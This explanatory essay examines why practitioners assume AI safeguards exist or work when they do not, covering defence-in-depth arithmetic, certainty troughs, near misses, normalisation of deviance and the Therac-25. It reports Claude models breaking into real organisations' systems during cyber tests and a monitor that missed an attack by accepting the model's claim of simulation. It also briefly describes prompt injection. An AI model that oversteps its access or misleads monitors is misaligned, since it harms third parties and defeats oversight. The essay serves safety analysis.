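# Overestimating the engineering of AI products, and its effect on expert risk judgment

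## What it means to assume a safeguard that is not there

An AI product consists of a model and the engineering around it, including filters on inputs and outputs, limits on what the model can access, logs, and people who review them. Anyone assessing how dangerous the product is has to judge that engineering too, often from someone else's description, which may be wrong. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a report by the AI developer Anthropic, describes how the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests with an open internet connection, which both Anthropic and its testing contractor believed were cut off from the internet.

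A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or catch harm from an AI system, such as a word filter or a rule that two people must sign off a release. The claim to be tested is that practitioners and adjacent experts often believe a safeguard is in place when it is missing, switched off or narrower than they think, and that this belief lowers their estimate of the risk, which then affects what they launch, buy and approve. Practitioners are the people who build, test or run AI systems. Adjacent experts have expertise in a related field, such as security or policy, but did not build the part in question.

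A former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. The essay uses two terms from older industries: inherent risk, which is the likelihood and severity of a bad outcome if nobody does anything about it, and residual risk, which is what remains after protective measures. The difference between them is how much the measures reduce the risk, "or at least, how much you think you're getting". An imagined safeguard doesn't change the inherent risk, but it makes the residual risk look smaller than it is.

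The essay also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre within minutes but may not discover a flat spare for years, until a puncture. Most safeguards are like the spare in that nobody needs them on an ordinary day, so ordinary use doesn't reveal that one is missing.

### The parts of a protected agent

Many of the AI systems at issue are agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. A chatbot can describe how to delete a company's live database, but as Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, an agent with the right access can do it in a single command.

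Suppose a small software firm lets an agent tidy its code and customer records overnight. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. A classifier, a separate model that checks each proposed action, blocks the ones it labels as dangerous. The firm also uses monitoring, which means that software or people review what the agent does and what it writes in its reasoning. In this case, a program does the review and alerts a member of staff if it finds a problem. Defence in depth means using several safeguards like these that should fail independently, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm.

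The firm learns rather little about this arrangement by checking the model alone. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying models do as chatbots, and their safety also depends on the prompts, tools and environment.

### Four questions inside "is it protected?"

Ask the firm's manager whether the agent is protected and the answer will probably be yes. That answer runs together four questions:

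- Existence: is the safeguard installed and switched on?
- Coverage: to what share of the system's uses does it actually apply?
- Effectiveness: where it applies, how often does it catch what it is there to catch?
- Response: when it raises an alarm, does anyone act?

A company can lose a safeguard by changing supplier. Suppose it switches from a provider's hosted chatbot to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and runs it on its own machines. The provider's filters and usage monitoring no longer apply, but staff who remember the hosted product can easily assume they still do.

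Language is an everyday example of a gap in coverage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, many of them spoken mainly in the Global South. A bank in Nairobi that relies on a safety score from English-language tests has learned much less about how safe its chatbot is for customers who write in Swahili than for those who write in English.

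It is harder to see from outside whether a safeguard works than whether it exists. Many products show users that an agent is running in a sandbox, which is good evidence that the sandbox exists but hardly any evidence that it works. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that these products do not show how sound the sandbox is, for instance how old it is or whether anything has leaked out of it. A health indicator might help, though a poor one would reassure people about a broken sandbox.

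An alarm can go unread, for example when it goes to a shared inbox while its owner is on leave. Even an alarm that someone reads may not lead to action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer. Bengio and colleagues list two general limits on human oversight: automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny, and the slowness of human decisions.

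How people respond to a safeguard even affects how researchers score it. Yang tested AI judges, models that decide whether an agent's action may go ahead, on 560 actions that ought to be blocked. One judge referred 47 of them to a human. A referral catches the action only if a human is there and says no, and Yang had no data on that. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals were counted as catches.

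### What a missing layer costs

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The calculation is simple if the layers fail independently. If each of the firm's three safeguards catches 90% of dangerous actions, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the classifier is not there but the manager still believes it is, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% the manager expects.

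Partial coverage raises the risk less than a missing safeguard does, but still by a lot. Suppose the classifier checks only 60% of the agent's uses because nobody connected it to jobs that staff start from the command line. It then catches 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of dangerous actions and misses 46%, so the total rises to 0.46%. Late responses have a similar effect. If the monitoring raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous actions and staff act in time on half the alarms, that layer stops only 45% of them, and the total is 0.55% even with the other two layers intact.

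The 0.46% figure assumes that dangerous actions are equally common in covered and uncovered uses, which may well be wrong. Anthropic concedes that its effort to monitor its own agents missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and it describes cybersecurity evaluations as unusually likely to produce the behaviour in question. If every dangerous action falls in the unchecked 40%, the firm's classifier catches none of them and the total returns to 1%.

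Usually nobody is certain whether a safeguard is there. Suppose the manager, when pressed, admits a 30% chance that the classifier was never switched on. The expected share is then 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.37%, and 0.30 of those 0.37 percentage points come from the possibility that the classifier is missing. Even at a 9% chance, the missing-classifier case contributes about as much as the case where everything works. The effect is larger when the safeguards are better. With three layers that each catch 99%, the nominal figure is one in a million, and the same 30% doubt about one of them multiplies it by about thirty.

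This is a small instance of a more general argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic allowance for error. They cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as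 closely as the top ones.

When a risk estimate is already tiny, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the danger. "The classifier is on" is the sort of premise that A includes.

### When one cause removes several layers

All these calculations treat the layers as independent, and Bengio and colleagues include independence in their definition of defence in depth, but engineers have to achieve it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they will all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same occasions, they will all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten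 add no protection.

The same applies to doubts about whether safeguards exist. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that each of the three layers is missing, independently of the others. Each layer then has an expected miss rate of 37%, and 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 5%. But if a single settings file switches on all three, and there is a 30% chance that the file is wrong, about 30% of dangerous actions get through on average. Asking about the layers one at a time would not reveal this difference, because the answer in both firms would be "70% sure" for each layer.

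Safeguards can also share less obvious causes of failure than a settings file. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the case of software that is written, defended and tested by similar AI models, which tend to make the same mistakes. A monitor can also inherit an error from the agent it watches. When Anthropic later ran its monitors on the test break-ins, one type would have missed an attack because it accepted the model's written claim that the surroundings were simulated. Measurements suggest that the type of layer matters. Two of Yang's AI judges both missed 5.2% of dangerous actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, while a set of fixed rules paired with a judge came close to the expected rate.

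Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see no feasible way to validate that components fail independently. They also see no strong reason to expect it, because some situations are hard to interpret and may cause every component to fail at once. They still think a system with diverse components is generally more reliable than one without, but they doubt that anyone can quantify the benefit in a particular case. The firm's 0.1% is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

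### What would count as proof

Showing that a false belief in a safeguard distorted someone's judgment requires three pieces of evidence, all about the same people and the same system.

Saying that someone assumed a safeguard existed requires evidence that they believed it. A design document, survey answer or risk assessment from before the failure is good evidence. Later recollection is weaker, because people who have just had an accident may have reasons to say they never knew the safeguard was missing.

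There must also be evidence of the system's actual state at the time, from its configuration, an audit or an inquiry. The date matters because a filter that an auditor finds switched off in August may have been running in March.

The remaining requirement, and the hardest to meet, is that the belief changed the judgment. An engineer can be wrong about a filter and still give the same risk rating as they would have otherwise, because the rating never depended on the filter. The best evidence would be an experiment comparing the ratings of people told that the safeguard is present with those of people told that it is absent. The next best is a case where someone learns that the safeguard is missing and revises their rating. A written assessment that cites the safeguard as the reason for a low rating is also some evidence, but a launch that merely followed the mistaken belief is very weak evidence.

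Even when a gap is well documented, people may have known the protection was missing and gone ahead anyway, as they do in crewed spaceflight. According to the MIRI essay, NASA's threshold for a single mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, the real failure rate of crewed launches is nearer 1%, and everyone involved knows the danger. A single event can involve both accepted and unnoticed gaps. Anthropic deliberately ran its test models without their usual classifiers to measure what the models could do, but it did not know about the open connection. A dated waiver or a ticket opened before the event would suggest that people had accepted the gap.

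People may also have understood the engineering roughly correctly but misjudged the AI. In that case, they knew what the sandbox could contain but underestimated what the model was able or inclined to do. The two errors are easy to confuse after the fact. Anthropic first described its test break-ins as closer to an operational failure, then, after a longer analysis, put much more weight on the models' own reckless behaviour. A false belief about a safeguard does not explain the harm if the harm would have occurred even with the safeguard people thought they had.

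A missing safeguard may be the result of an ordinary operating mistake, such as the mistyped network rules found in every industry, rather than general overconfidence in safeguards. The direction of the mistakes is only weak evidence of which it was. Random slips should leave protections too strict about as often as too lax, but users complain within a day about a filter that blocks too much, and someone fixes it, while nobody complains about a filter that is off. Undiscovered mistakes will therefore lean towards missing safeguards even if nobody is biased. Showing overconfidence requires evidence that people skipped a check because they took the safeguard for granted.

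Outsiders may also make the opposite error and overlook real protections. A reader who hears that a model attacked live systems in a test could conclude that the public product would do the same, though Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. In the firm's terms, an outsider who counts two layers when three are working estimates 1% when the true figure is 0.1%, a tenfold error like the manager's. Incident reports are a poor guide to how common this error is, because a safeguard that works seldom leaves an incident to report.

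## Why people close to a technology may trust it more than its builders do

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that, among people working on nuclear missiles, those who depended on the technology but had not built it trusted it most. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most and strangers to fear it. If the pattern holds for AI, people who depend on a safeguard but did not build it are the most likely to believe it exists when it does not.

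### The certainty trough

MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) traces how American engineers made long-range missiles accurate, and how other people came to believe the accuracy figures. Nobody could check the figures directly, so people had to infer wartime accuracy from test flights. Land-based missiles flew their long-range tests from California to an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, through a different part of the earth's gravity field.

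MacKenzie interviewed people across the missile world, and their attitudes fell roughly into three groups according to their distance from the work that produced the figures:

- Producers of the knowledge, such as guidance engineers, knew which assumptions the figures rested on and had real doubts about them.
- Committed users belonged to the missile programmes or relied on them, but took the figures from someone else. They were the most certain.
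- Outsiders were estranged from the programmes or committed to a competing technology, such as the crewed bomber. They had strong doubts.

On a graph with uncertainty on the vertical axis and distance on the horizontal one, the line starts high, dips for the committed users and rises again. The dip is the certainty trough. (The name is a little confusing, since certainty is at its highest there.)

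The curve is a sketch with no units on either axis, and MacKenzie still drew it that way in 1998, though by then several pieces of research suggested the same shape. Interviews also have a weakness here, because an officer responsible for the missile may be less free than an engineer to express doubt to a visiting sociologist. The curve describes only confidence, and no war ever tested the missiles, so the committed users may have been right. An AI classifier is easier to check, since someone can feed it dangerous actions and count the ones it misses.

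Suppose the small software firm whose agent tidies its code overnight bought its classifier from a supplier. The supplier's engineer remembers which kinds of command the classifier kept missing in training. The firm's manager has read the product page and seen the classifier block things. A consultant who sells a competing product doubts that it works at all. MacKenzie's curve predicts that the manager will be the most confident of the three that the classifier works.

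Many adjacent experts are in the manager's position. A policy specialist at an AI company may cite a classifier in a risk assessment without having seen its test results, and an outside evaluator may run tests in a sandbox that another firm configured. The prediction applies only to adjacent experts who rely on the product or whose work assumes it is sound. Security researchers whose job is to break filters also know a lot about them, but they fall outside the trough because their work gives them good reason to doubt the filters.

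The trough implies that some people can be ignorant of a gap that others have knowingly accepted. The supplier's engineer knows about the missed commands and has accepted them, while the buyer's manager has never heard of them. An investigator who found the engineer's dated ticket might conclude that "the company" had accepted the risk, which would be true only of the supplier. It would count against the trough if builders were as confident in a given safeguard as the people who depend on it, or if the safeguard's critics were the most certain that it worked.

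### What gets lost on the way to the user

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, had made a simpler claim in the 1980s, that distance lends enchantment. Scientists who run an experiment see the failed runs and the judgment calls. Most of these details are lost as the result passes to colleagues in other fields, then to textbooks and the public, so people are more certain of the result the further they are from the research.

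*You cannot be serious!* (Collins and Evans, 2008) examines an example from tennis, the Hawk-Eye system, which reconstructs a ball's flight from camera images. In the 2007 Wimbledon men's final, viewers saw a clean Hawk-Eye animation that put a disputed ball in by 1 mm and displayed no margin of error. The maker put the system's average error at 3.6 mm and conceded on its website that it could not prove conclusively that the ball was in.

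Official testing had the same weakness. The International Tennis Federation told Collins and Evans that a full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 bounces, and that only around 10% of those landed within 5 mm of the line. The tests therefore provided the least evidence about the close calls that players dispute. A pass mark for the whole system did not show how few close calls had been tested, just as a classifier's overall score can hide how few of the test cases resembled a real attack.

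Collins and Evans did not survey viewers, so their example shows how certainty could grow but not how much it did. People who pass a result on may also add certainty of their own. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) reports Virginia Leavell's finding that experts who over-amplify AI outputs risk creating illusions of certainty.

Collins expects the people furthest from a technology to be the most certain about it, while MacKenzie expects distant people who dislike it to be among the least certain. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) suggests that attitude does matter. In its experiment on national security decisions, people could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI. Respondents with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to switch when they learned that the system had completed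 "extensive testing and training". Those with the least trust tended to avoid the AI's advice.

That result is some evidence that describing a protective measure can change what people do. It does not settle the question for AI products, because respondents decided whether to follow advice and did not rate a risk. The study also measured trust in AI, not closeness to its production, and people far from its production can still trust it a great deal.

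According to the "distance lends enchantment" theory, users trust a technology more than its builders do because they never hear the builders' caveats. The theory would be wrong if people passed on these warnings at each handover, so that a buyer estimated a filter's miss rate as cautiously as its developer did, and with as wide a range.

### Builders who believe their own models

In a 2005 study of the computer models that scientists use to project climate change, Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. Lahsen found that modellers were sometimes less able than some of their users to identify the models' shortcomings. In Lahsen's reading, the trough in MacKenzie's curve assumes that producers are the best judges of accuracy. The study therefore casts doubt on the remedy the curve encourages, which is to ask the builders.

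Other accounts of the same profession support MacKenzie. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Behind the climate hype*, that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them". The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land* similarly reports that people who work closely with climate models recognise that the models are likely to be wrong. But these are general statements of humility, and a modeller can sincerely make one and still treat a simulated ocean as the real one while working. Lahsen's method was better suited to detecting this because it included observing people at work.

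Lahsen also objected that "producer" and "user" are hard to tell apart. Climate models are built at several sites, and a team that writes the code for clouds may take the code for oceans from somebody else. The team is then a producer of one part and a user of the other.

This pattern fits AI products fairly well. The engineer who trained the firm's classifier may know nothing about the sandbox, and the person who configured the sandbox may trust the classifier without checking it. Each doubts the layer they built but trusts the other, so everyone who built the system could meet and nobody there would doubt the system as a whole. To usefully predict who will trust too much, we therefore have to specify which safeguard we mean as well as which person.

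The objection about overconfident builders is more serious. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of dangerous actions. If its engineer estimates 90% and the manager estimates 99%, the trough describes them correctly, and talking to the engineer would correct the manager, who expects a tenth of the true number of misses. If the engineer also estimates 99%, the same conversation would leave the manager's error in place and let the manager cite an expert in support of it.

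Lahsen's study doesn't establish how often the second case occurs, and its claim is limited to "sometimes" and "some users." Climate projections can also take decades to check, whereas a developer can test a classifier the same day, so builders who test often should be harder to fool. It would count against Lahsen's view if builders regularly estimated the performance of their own safeguards more accurately than the best-informed users did. Where the view is right, the builders don't know about the problem either, so there may be no earlier ticket or waiver that records it.

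### Knowing how to use a thing and knowing how it works

People can work with a thing every day and still misjudge how well they understand it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this in a series of experiments in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, tried a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. Their initial overestimate is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

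The illusion was stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The experiments are therefore more relevant to judgments about how well a safeguard works and what it covers than to judgments about whether it exists. They suggest, for example, that people are more likely to overestimate their understanding of how a filter would stop an agent that splits a forbidden command into four harmless ones than their knowledge of whether the filter is on.

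Later studies also find that people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, but the fall is small. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. In one, the average rating for devices fell from 3.38 to 3.13, and in another from 4.22 to 3.82. Ratings for procedures did not fall significantly in the study that included them. The researchers also tested whether power makes the illusion worse, which would matter for managers who approve launches. Participants who had imagined themselves in a powerful role showed a slightly larger fall in the first study, but the other two studies found no such effect.

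Körner and colleagues had trained judges score the explanations, which the original design did not do. In the first study, the judges' scores for devices were lower than the participants' initial ratings, at least among those who felt powerful. In the second study, they were slightly higher. Participants in that study lost confidence after explaining even though, by the judges' standard, they had not initially been overconfident. The judges were undergraduates, so their scores aren't definitive, but a drop in self-rating is an imperfect measure of how overconfident someone was.

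Another problem with reading the drop as the discovery of a particular gap is that trying to explain one thing seems to make people feel less knowledgeable in general. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered experiments (240, 327 and 264 participants) in which people explained one thing and then re-rated their understanding of several. Trying to explain how a zip works lowered people's ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. Meyers and colleagues point out that merely asking for a rating twice can also lower it, so their second and third experiments included comparison groups who explained nothing.

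Participants in these studies mostly explained household objects, and results from students may not apply to AI engineers. But *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have reported the illusion in experts too, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may overrate the depth of their own explanations in the same way.

Two suggested causes fit software work closely. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people swap a hard question for an easier one. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it. Likewise, a developer who can add a moderation filter to a product with one line of code may feel they understand the filter. The other suggested cause is easy access to information. People may believe they know whatever they could look up, and *Illusions of Understanding in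 the Sciences* predicts that this habit will grow as AI supplies explanations on demand. Having a supplier's safety documentation open in a browser tab could similarly make a developer feel they know what it says, even if they haven't read it.

People may be more wary of AI than of everyday devices such as zips, because they have heard that AI models are hard to understand. But they may not be as wary of the human parts of a safeguard. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, describes research in which people failed to notice how opaque human decisions are. If people also overlook this in safeguards, "a person reviews every alert" may reassure them more than it should, because nobody asks how the person decides.

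If the illusion of explanatory depth causes this trust, people close to a technology should understand it less well than they think. Interviews will miss this unless they ask for an explanation, because people notice the gap in their understanding only when they try to explain. Asking people to explain might therefore correct their overconfidence as well as reveal it. The illusion would not account for a team whose members could correctly describe, step by step, how a safeguard would stop an attack but still overestimated how often it did.

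### Near misses

An engineer who understands a safeguard well can still worry less about its absence after a few near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. Suppose the firm's agent tries to delete the customer records one night and fails only because the database is down for maintenance. The manager could see this as an alarming failure of the classifier or as a night on which the firm lost nothing.

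In their first study, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a success and a near miss, but significantly differently after a failure. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so professional experience with risky missions did not remove the effect.

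The second set of studies was about choices. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover day by day and decided how much risk of wheel damage to take. Everyone saw the data on failures, but only some participants received a final paragraph about near misses, according to Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement. Those who received it were more likely to choose the riskier course.

Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they assigned to failure. Their feeling of safety therefore seems not to have come from a reasonable inference that past escapes showed the danger to be smaller than the data implied. The researchers speculate that the feeling comes from quick association and the probability from following rules.

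In an AI company, the person signing the risk form might feel calmer and approve the launch while the risk estimate on the form stays at 5%. Comparing written ratings from before and after would then show no change, so detecting the effect would require studying the launch decision.

Organisations can make near misses even harder to learn from by not reviewing them. Harvard Business Review's *Management Lessons from Mars* observes that NASA's celebrated 1997 Pathfinder mission could have contained as many mistakes as the Polar Lander that failed in 1999. NASA will never know, because it did not review its successes in detail. Returning to the subject in 2023, Tinsley attributes some of this failure to learn to bad leadership, but also points to more basic psychology.

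Near misses don't always reassure people. In later experiments that Tinsley and Dillon published with Matthew Cronin in 2012, people took more precautions after near misses that made them think "that almost happened", but became complacent after ones they saw as disasters that didn't happen. A team that became stricter after a lucky escape would be evidence against the simple version of the theory, but not the later one.

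The rover experiments are mainly evidence for acceptance, because participants had the failure data and took the risk anyway. The equivalent in an AI company would be an engineer who knows the classifier is off, has watched the agent run for a month without it, and no longer treats turning it on as urgent.

### When the departure becomes the standard

Over years, reassurance of this kind can change what a whole organisation regards as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers knew about the damage and analysed it, and each time the shuttle came back, they widened the range of damage they considered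 acceptable.

Vaughan used "deviance" to mean a departure from the group's own earlier standard. The people involved did not feel that they were breaking a rule, because their standard had changed along with their practice. Normalisation therefore differs from a calculated gamble, in which someone knowingly violates the standard.

Normalisation begins as a clear case of accepting a known gap. But at NASA, people accepted one danger partly because they believed in a backup that the official classification no longer recognised. The joint had a second O-ring, which NASA formally stopped counting on in December 1982, yet the presidential commission on the accident found that some managers and engineers went on treating it as protection. Staff turnover can have a similar result, because the person who first switched off a check knows it was an exception, while someone hired two years later may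 never learn that the check existed.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison (2025) quoted and endorsed it that December under the same title. Rehberger is mainly concerned that companies let the output of language models trigger consequential actions, although the models do not reliably follow instructions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email for the model to read and obey. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies lower their guard or drop human oversight and, in Rehberger's words, confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

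How much a quiet period should reassure anyone depends on how often attackers try. Go back to the firm's manager, who admits a 30% chance that the classifier was never switched on. Suppose that an attack would certainly succeed and be noticed if the classifier is off, and would certainly fail if it is on. If there is a 1% chance of an attack in any month, a year without harm has a probability of 0.99¹², or about 89%, even with the classifier off. The manager's 30% should then fall only to

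(0.3 × 0.89) / (0.3 × 0.89 + 0.7) ≈ 28%.

If the chance of an attack were 20% each month, a harmless year would be much less likely to happen by luck (0.8¹², about 7%), and the same calculation would reduce the doubt to about 3%. The companies Rehberger describes reason as if attacks were this frequent, when they may be rarer. They also may not know how often they are attacked, because a failed prompt injection can go unnoticed.

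Rehberger's argument covers both kinds of error. A company that drops human approval because "it worked last time" knows what it removed, while one that takes a year without incidents as proof that its filters work has a false belief about them. Checking for an older standard distinguishes the two. If earlier documents required human approval and later ones quietly stopped requiring it, that is normalisation. If nobody ever required approval, no standard drifted and the error needs another explanation. Firms that tightened their rules during long periods without incidents would also count against the theory.

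Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, drew on many anecdotes from a career in software to argue that this process is also common in ordinary software firms. The anecdotes don't show how often it happens, but they suggest that engineers at an AI company with a disabled check may have brought the habit from the software industry.

### Habits from ordinary software

Engineers may also have carried over beliefs from ordinary software. Some writers on AI safety argue that people have learned sound lessons from four decades of experience with ordinary programs, and that these lessons fail for AI models. When an ordinary program does something harmful, it is because someone made a mistake in the code. A programmer can find the mistake by reading the code, correct it and add a test so that it won't return. A product that has had ten years of such fixes is usually more reliable than a new one.

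A language model's behaviour comes mostly from training, so there may be no faulty line of code to find when it misbehaves. The training data is also too large for anyone to read through. FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, contains about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take one person more than 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but they can confirm the fix only for the prompts they try, and a slightly different wording may bring the bad behaviour back. A product's long record of service is also weaker evidence of reliability, because the supplier may replace the underlying model while keeping the same name and interface.

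As it stands, this argument is about people misjudging the AI, so it competes with the idea that they misjudge the engineering around it. The two ideas overlap when the safeguard is itself a model. Suppose someone finds a phrase that gets past the firm's classifier, and the supplier retrains the classifier to block it. A manager who thinks of the classifier as ordinary software will consider the hole fixed, but the supplier has shown only that the classifier now catches that phrase and any variants the supplier tested.

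The sandbox, the permissions, the network rules and the settings file that switches on the learned classifier are mostly ordinary code, so the usual habits of reading, testing and fixing code are the right ones for them. An engineer who missed an open network connection failed to apply those habits rather than trusting them too much. The argument that engineers trust the lessons of ordinary software too much therefore explains mistakes about how well a learned safeguard works much better than it explains a belief in a safeguard that is missing.

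It also makes ordinary software sound tidier than it is. Old bugs do return, and large systems spread over many machines can behave differently from one run to the next. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. The essay calls AI normal in the sense that electricity is normal, so a reader can accept its view and still deny that patching a model is like patching a program.

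If the argument is right, managers leave the risk in place out of ignorance, because a manager who believes the hole is fixed doesn't know there is a risk to accept. The argument so far rests more on plausibility than on measurement, but it would be simple to test. Researchers could ask experienced software engineers to estimate how often a repaired classifier and a repaired piece of ordinary code will fail again, then compare both estimates with the actual rates. If the engineers' estimate for the classifier is about right, they have not carried over their habit of trusting repairs to ordinary code.

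## What inquiries into earlier computer systems found about assumed protections

Accident inquiries can reveal false beliefs about safeguards, because investigators can compare what people wrote before an accident with what the machine did. They collect letters, manuals and risk analyses, question the people involved and examine the equipment. Occasionally the evidence also shows that a false belief changed a decision.

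Two of the three systems discussed here, the Therac-25 radiation machine and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, were not AI. Programmers wrote their instructions by hand, and the faults were ordinary bugs. These faults don't show how AI models behave, but the people who relied on the two systems still had to judge protections they mostly couldn't see. The third system, Uber's self-driving test car, is closer to today's AI agents.

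Inquiries happen only after something has gone wrong. Nobody investigates a company that removed a protection and was right to think it unnecessary, so these cases can't show how often people overestimate their safeguards. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes it easy to read an old memo as a warning.

Another weakness of the Therac-25 record is that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits and regulators' files. They caution that these documents may be wrong, and they had to infer most of what they knew about how the maker developed its software.

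### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdose or its complications.

The danger came from combining two treatments in one machine. Making X-rays takes an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. A turntable moves the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. For X-rays, this includes a filter that absorbs much of the output. If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient gets far too much radiation.

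The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the equipment was set up correctly. For the Therac-25, AECL relied mainly on software and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. The two models shared some code. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, later found that the Therac-20 had the same bug that had killed patients on the newer machine. On the Therac-20, the bug only blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week when new students were operating it. Anyone who took the Therac-20's clean record as evidence of reliable software was mistaken, because its hardware had prevented the harm.

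That bug caused two overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, then corrected it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the software did not register the correction and another part did, so the beam settings no longer matched the turntable. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a software check for this mismatch. The safeguard failed the question of whether it existed, one of the four questions about a safeguard.

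An overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. This time the software did check the turntable's position, but only when a counter was above zero. The counter was a single byte, which can only hold numbers up to 255. Each pass through the set-up routine added one, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the machine delivered the full beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

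AECL had estimated the probability of dangers of this kind in March 1983, more than two years before the first known overdose. It used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. It justified neither figure in its report. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and explicitly left out any that remained, so the analysis covered only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random electrical disturbances.

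Ord and colleagues' warning about very small risk estimates applies here. If the chance of a programming error that selected the wrong energy was even one in a million, the true figure was about 100,000 times AECL's estimate, however carefully the company had analyzed the hardware faults.

Operators heard a simpler version of the same assurances. An operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought it virtually impossible to overdose a patient. Yet the machine stopped frequently, with messages such as "Malfunction 54" that the manual didn't explain. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Nearly all were harmless, and operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, which was a small-scale form of the normalisation of deviance.

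Even an alert operator would have had trouble spotting the first Tyler overdose. The radiation had saturated the sensors that measured the dose, which made them read low, so the screen showed only 6 of the 202 requested units as delivered. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. The operator pressed "P" and the machine fired again.

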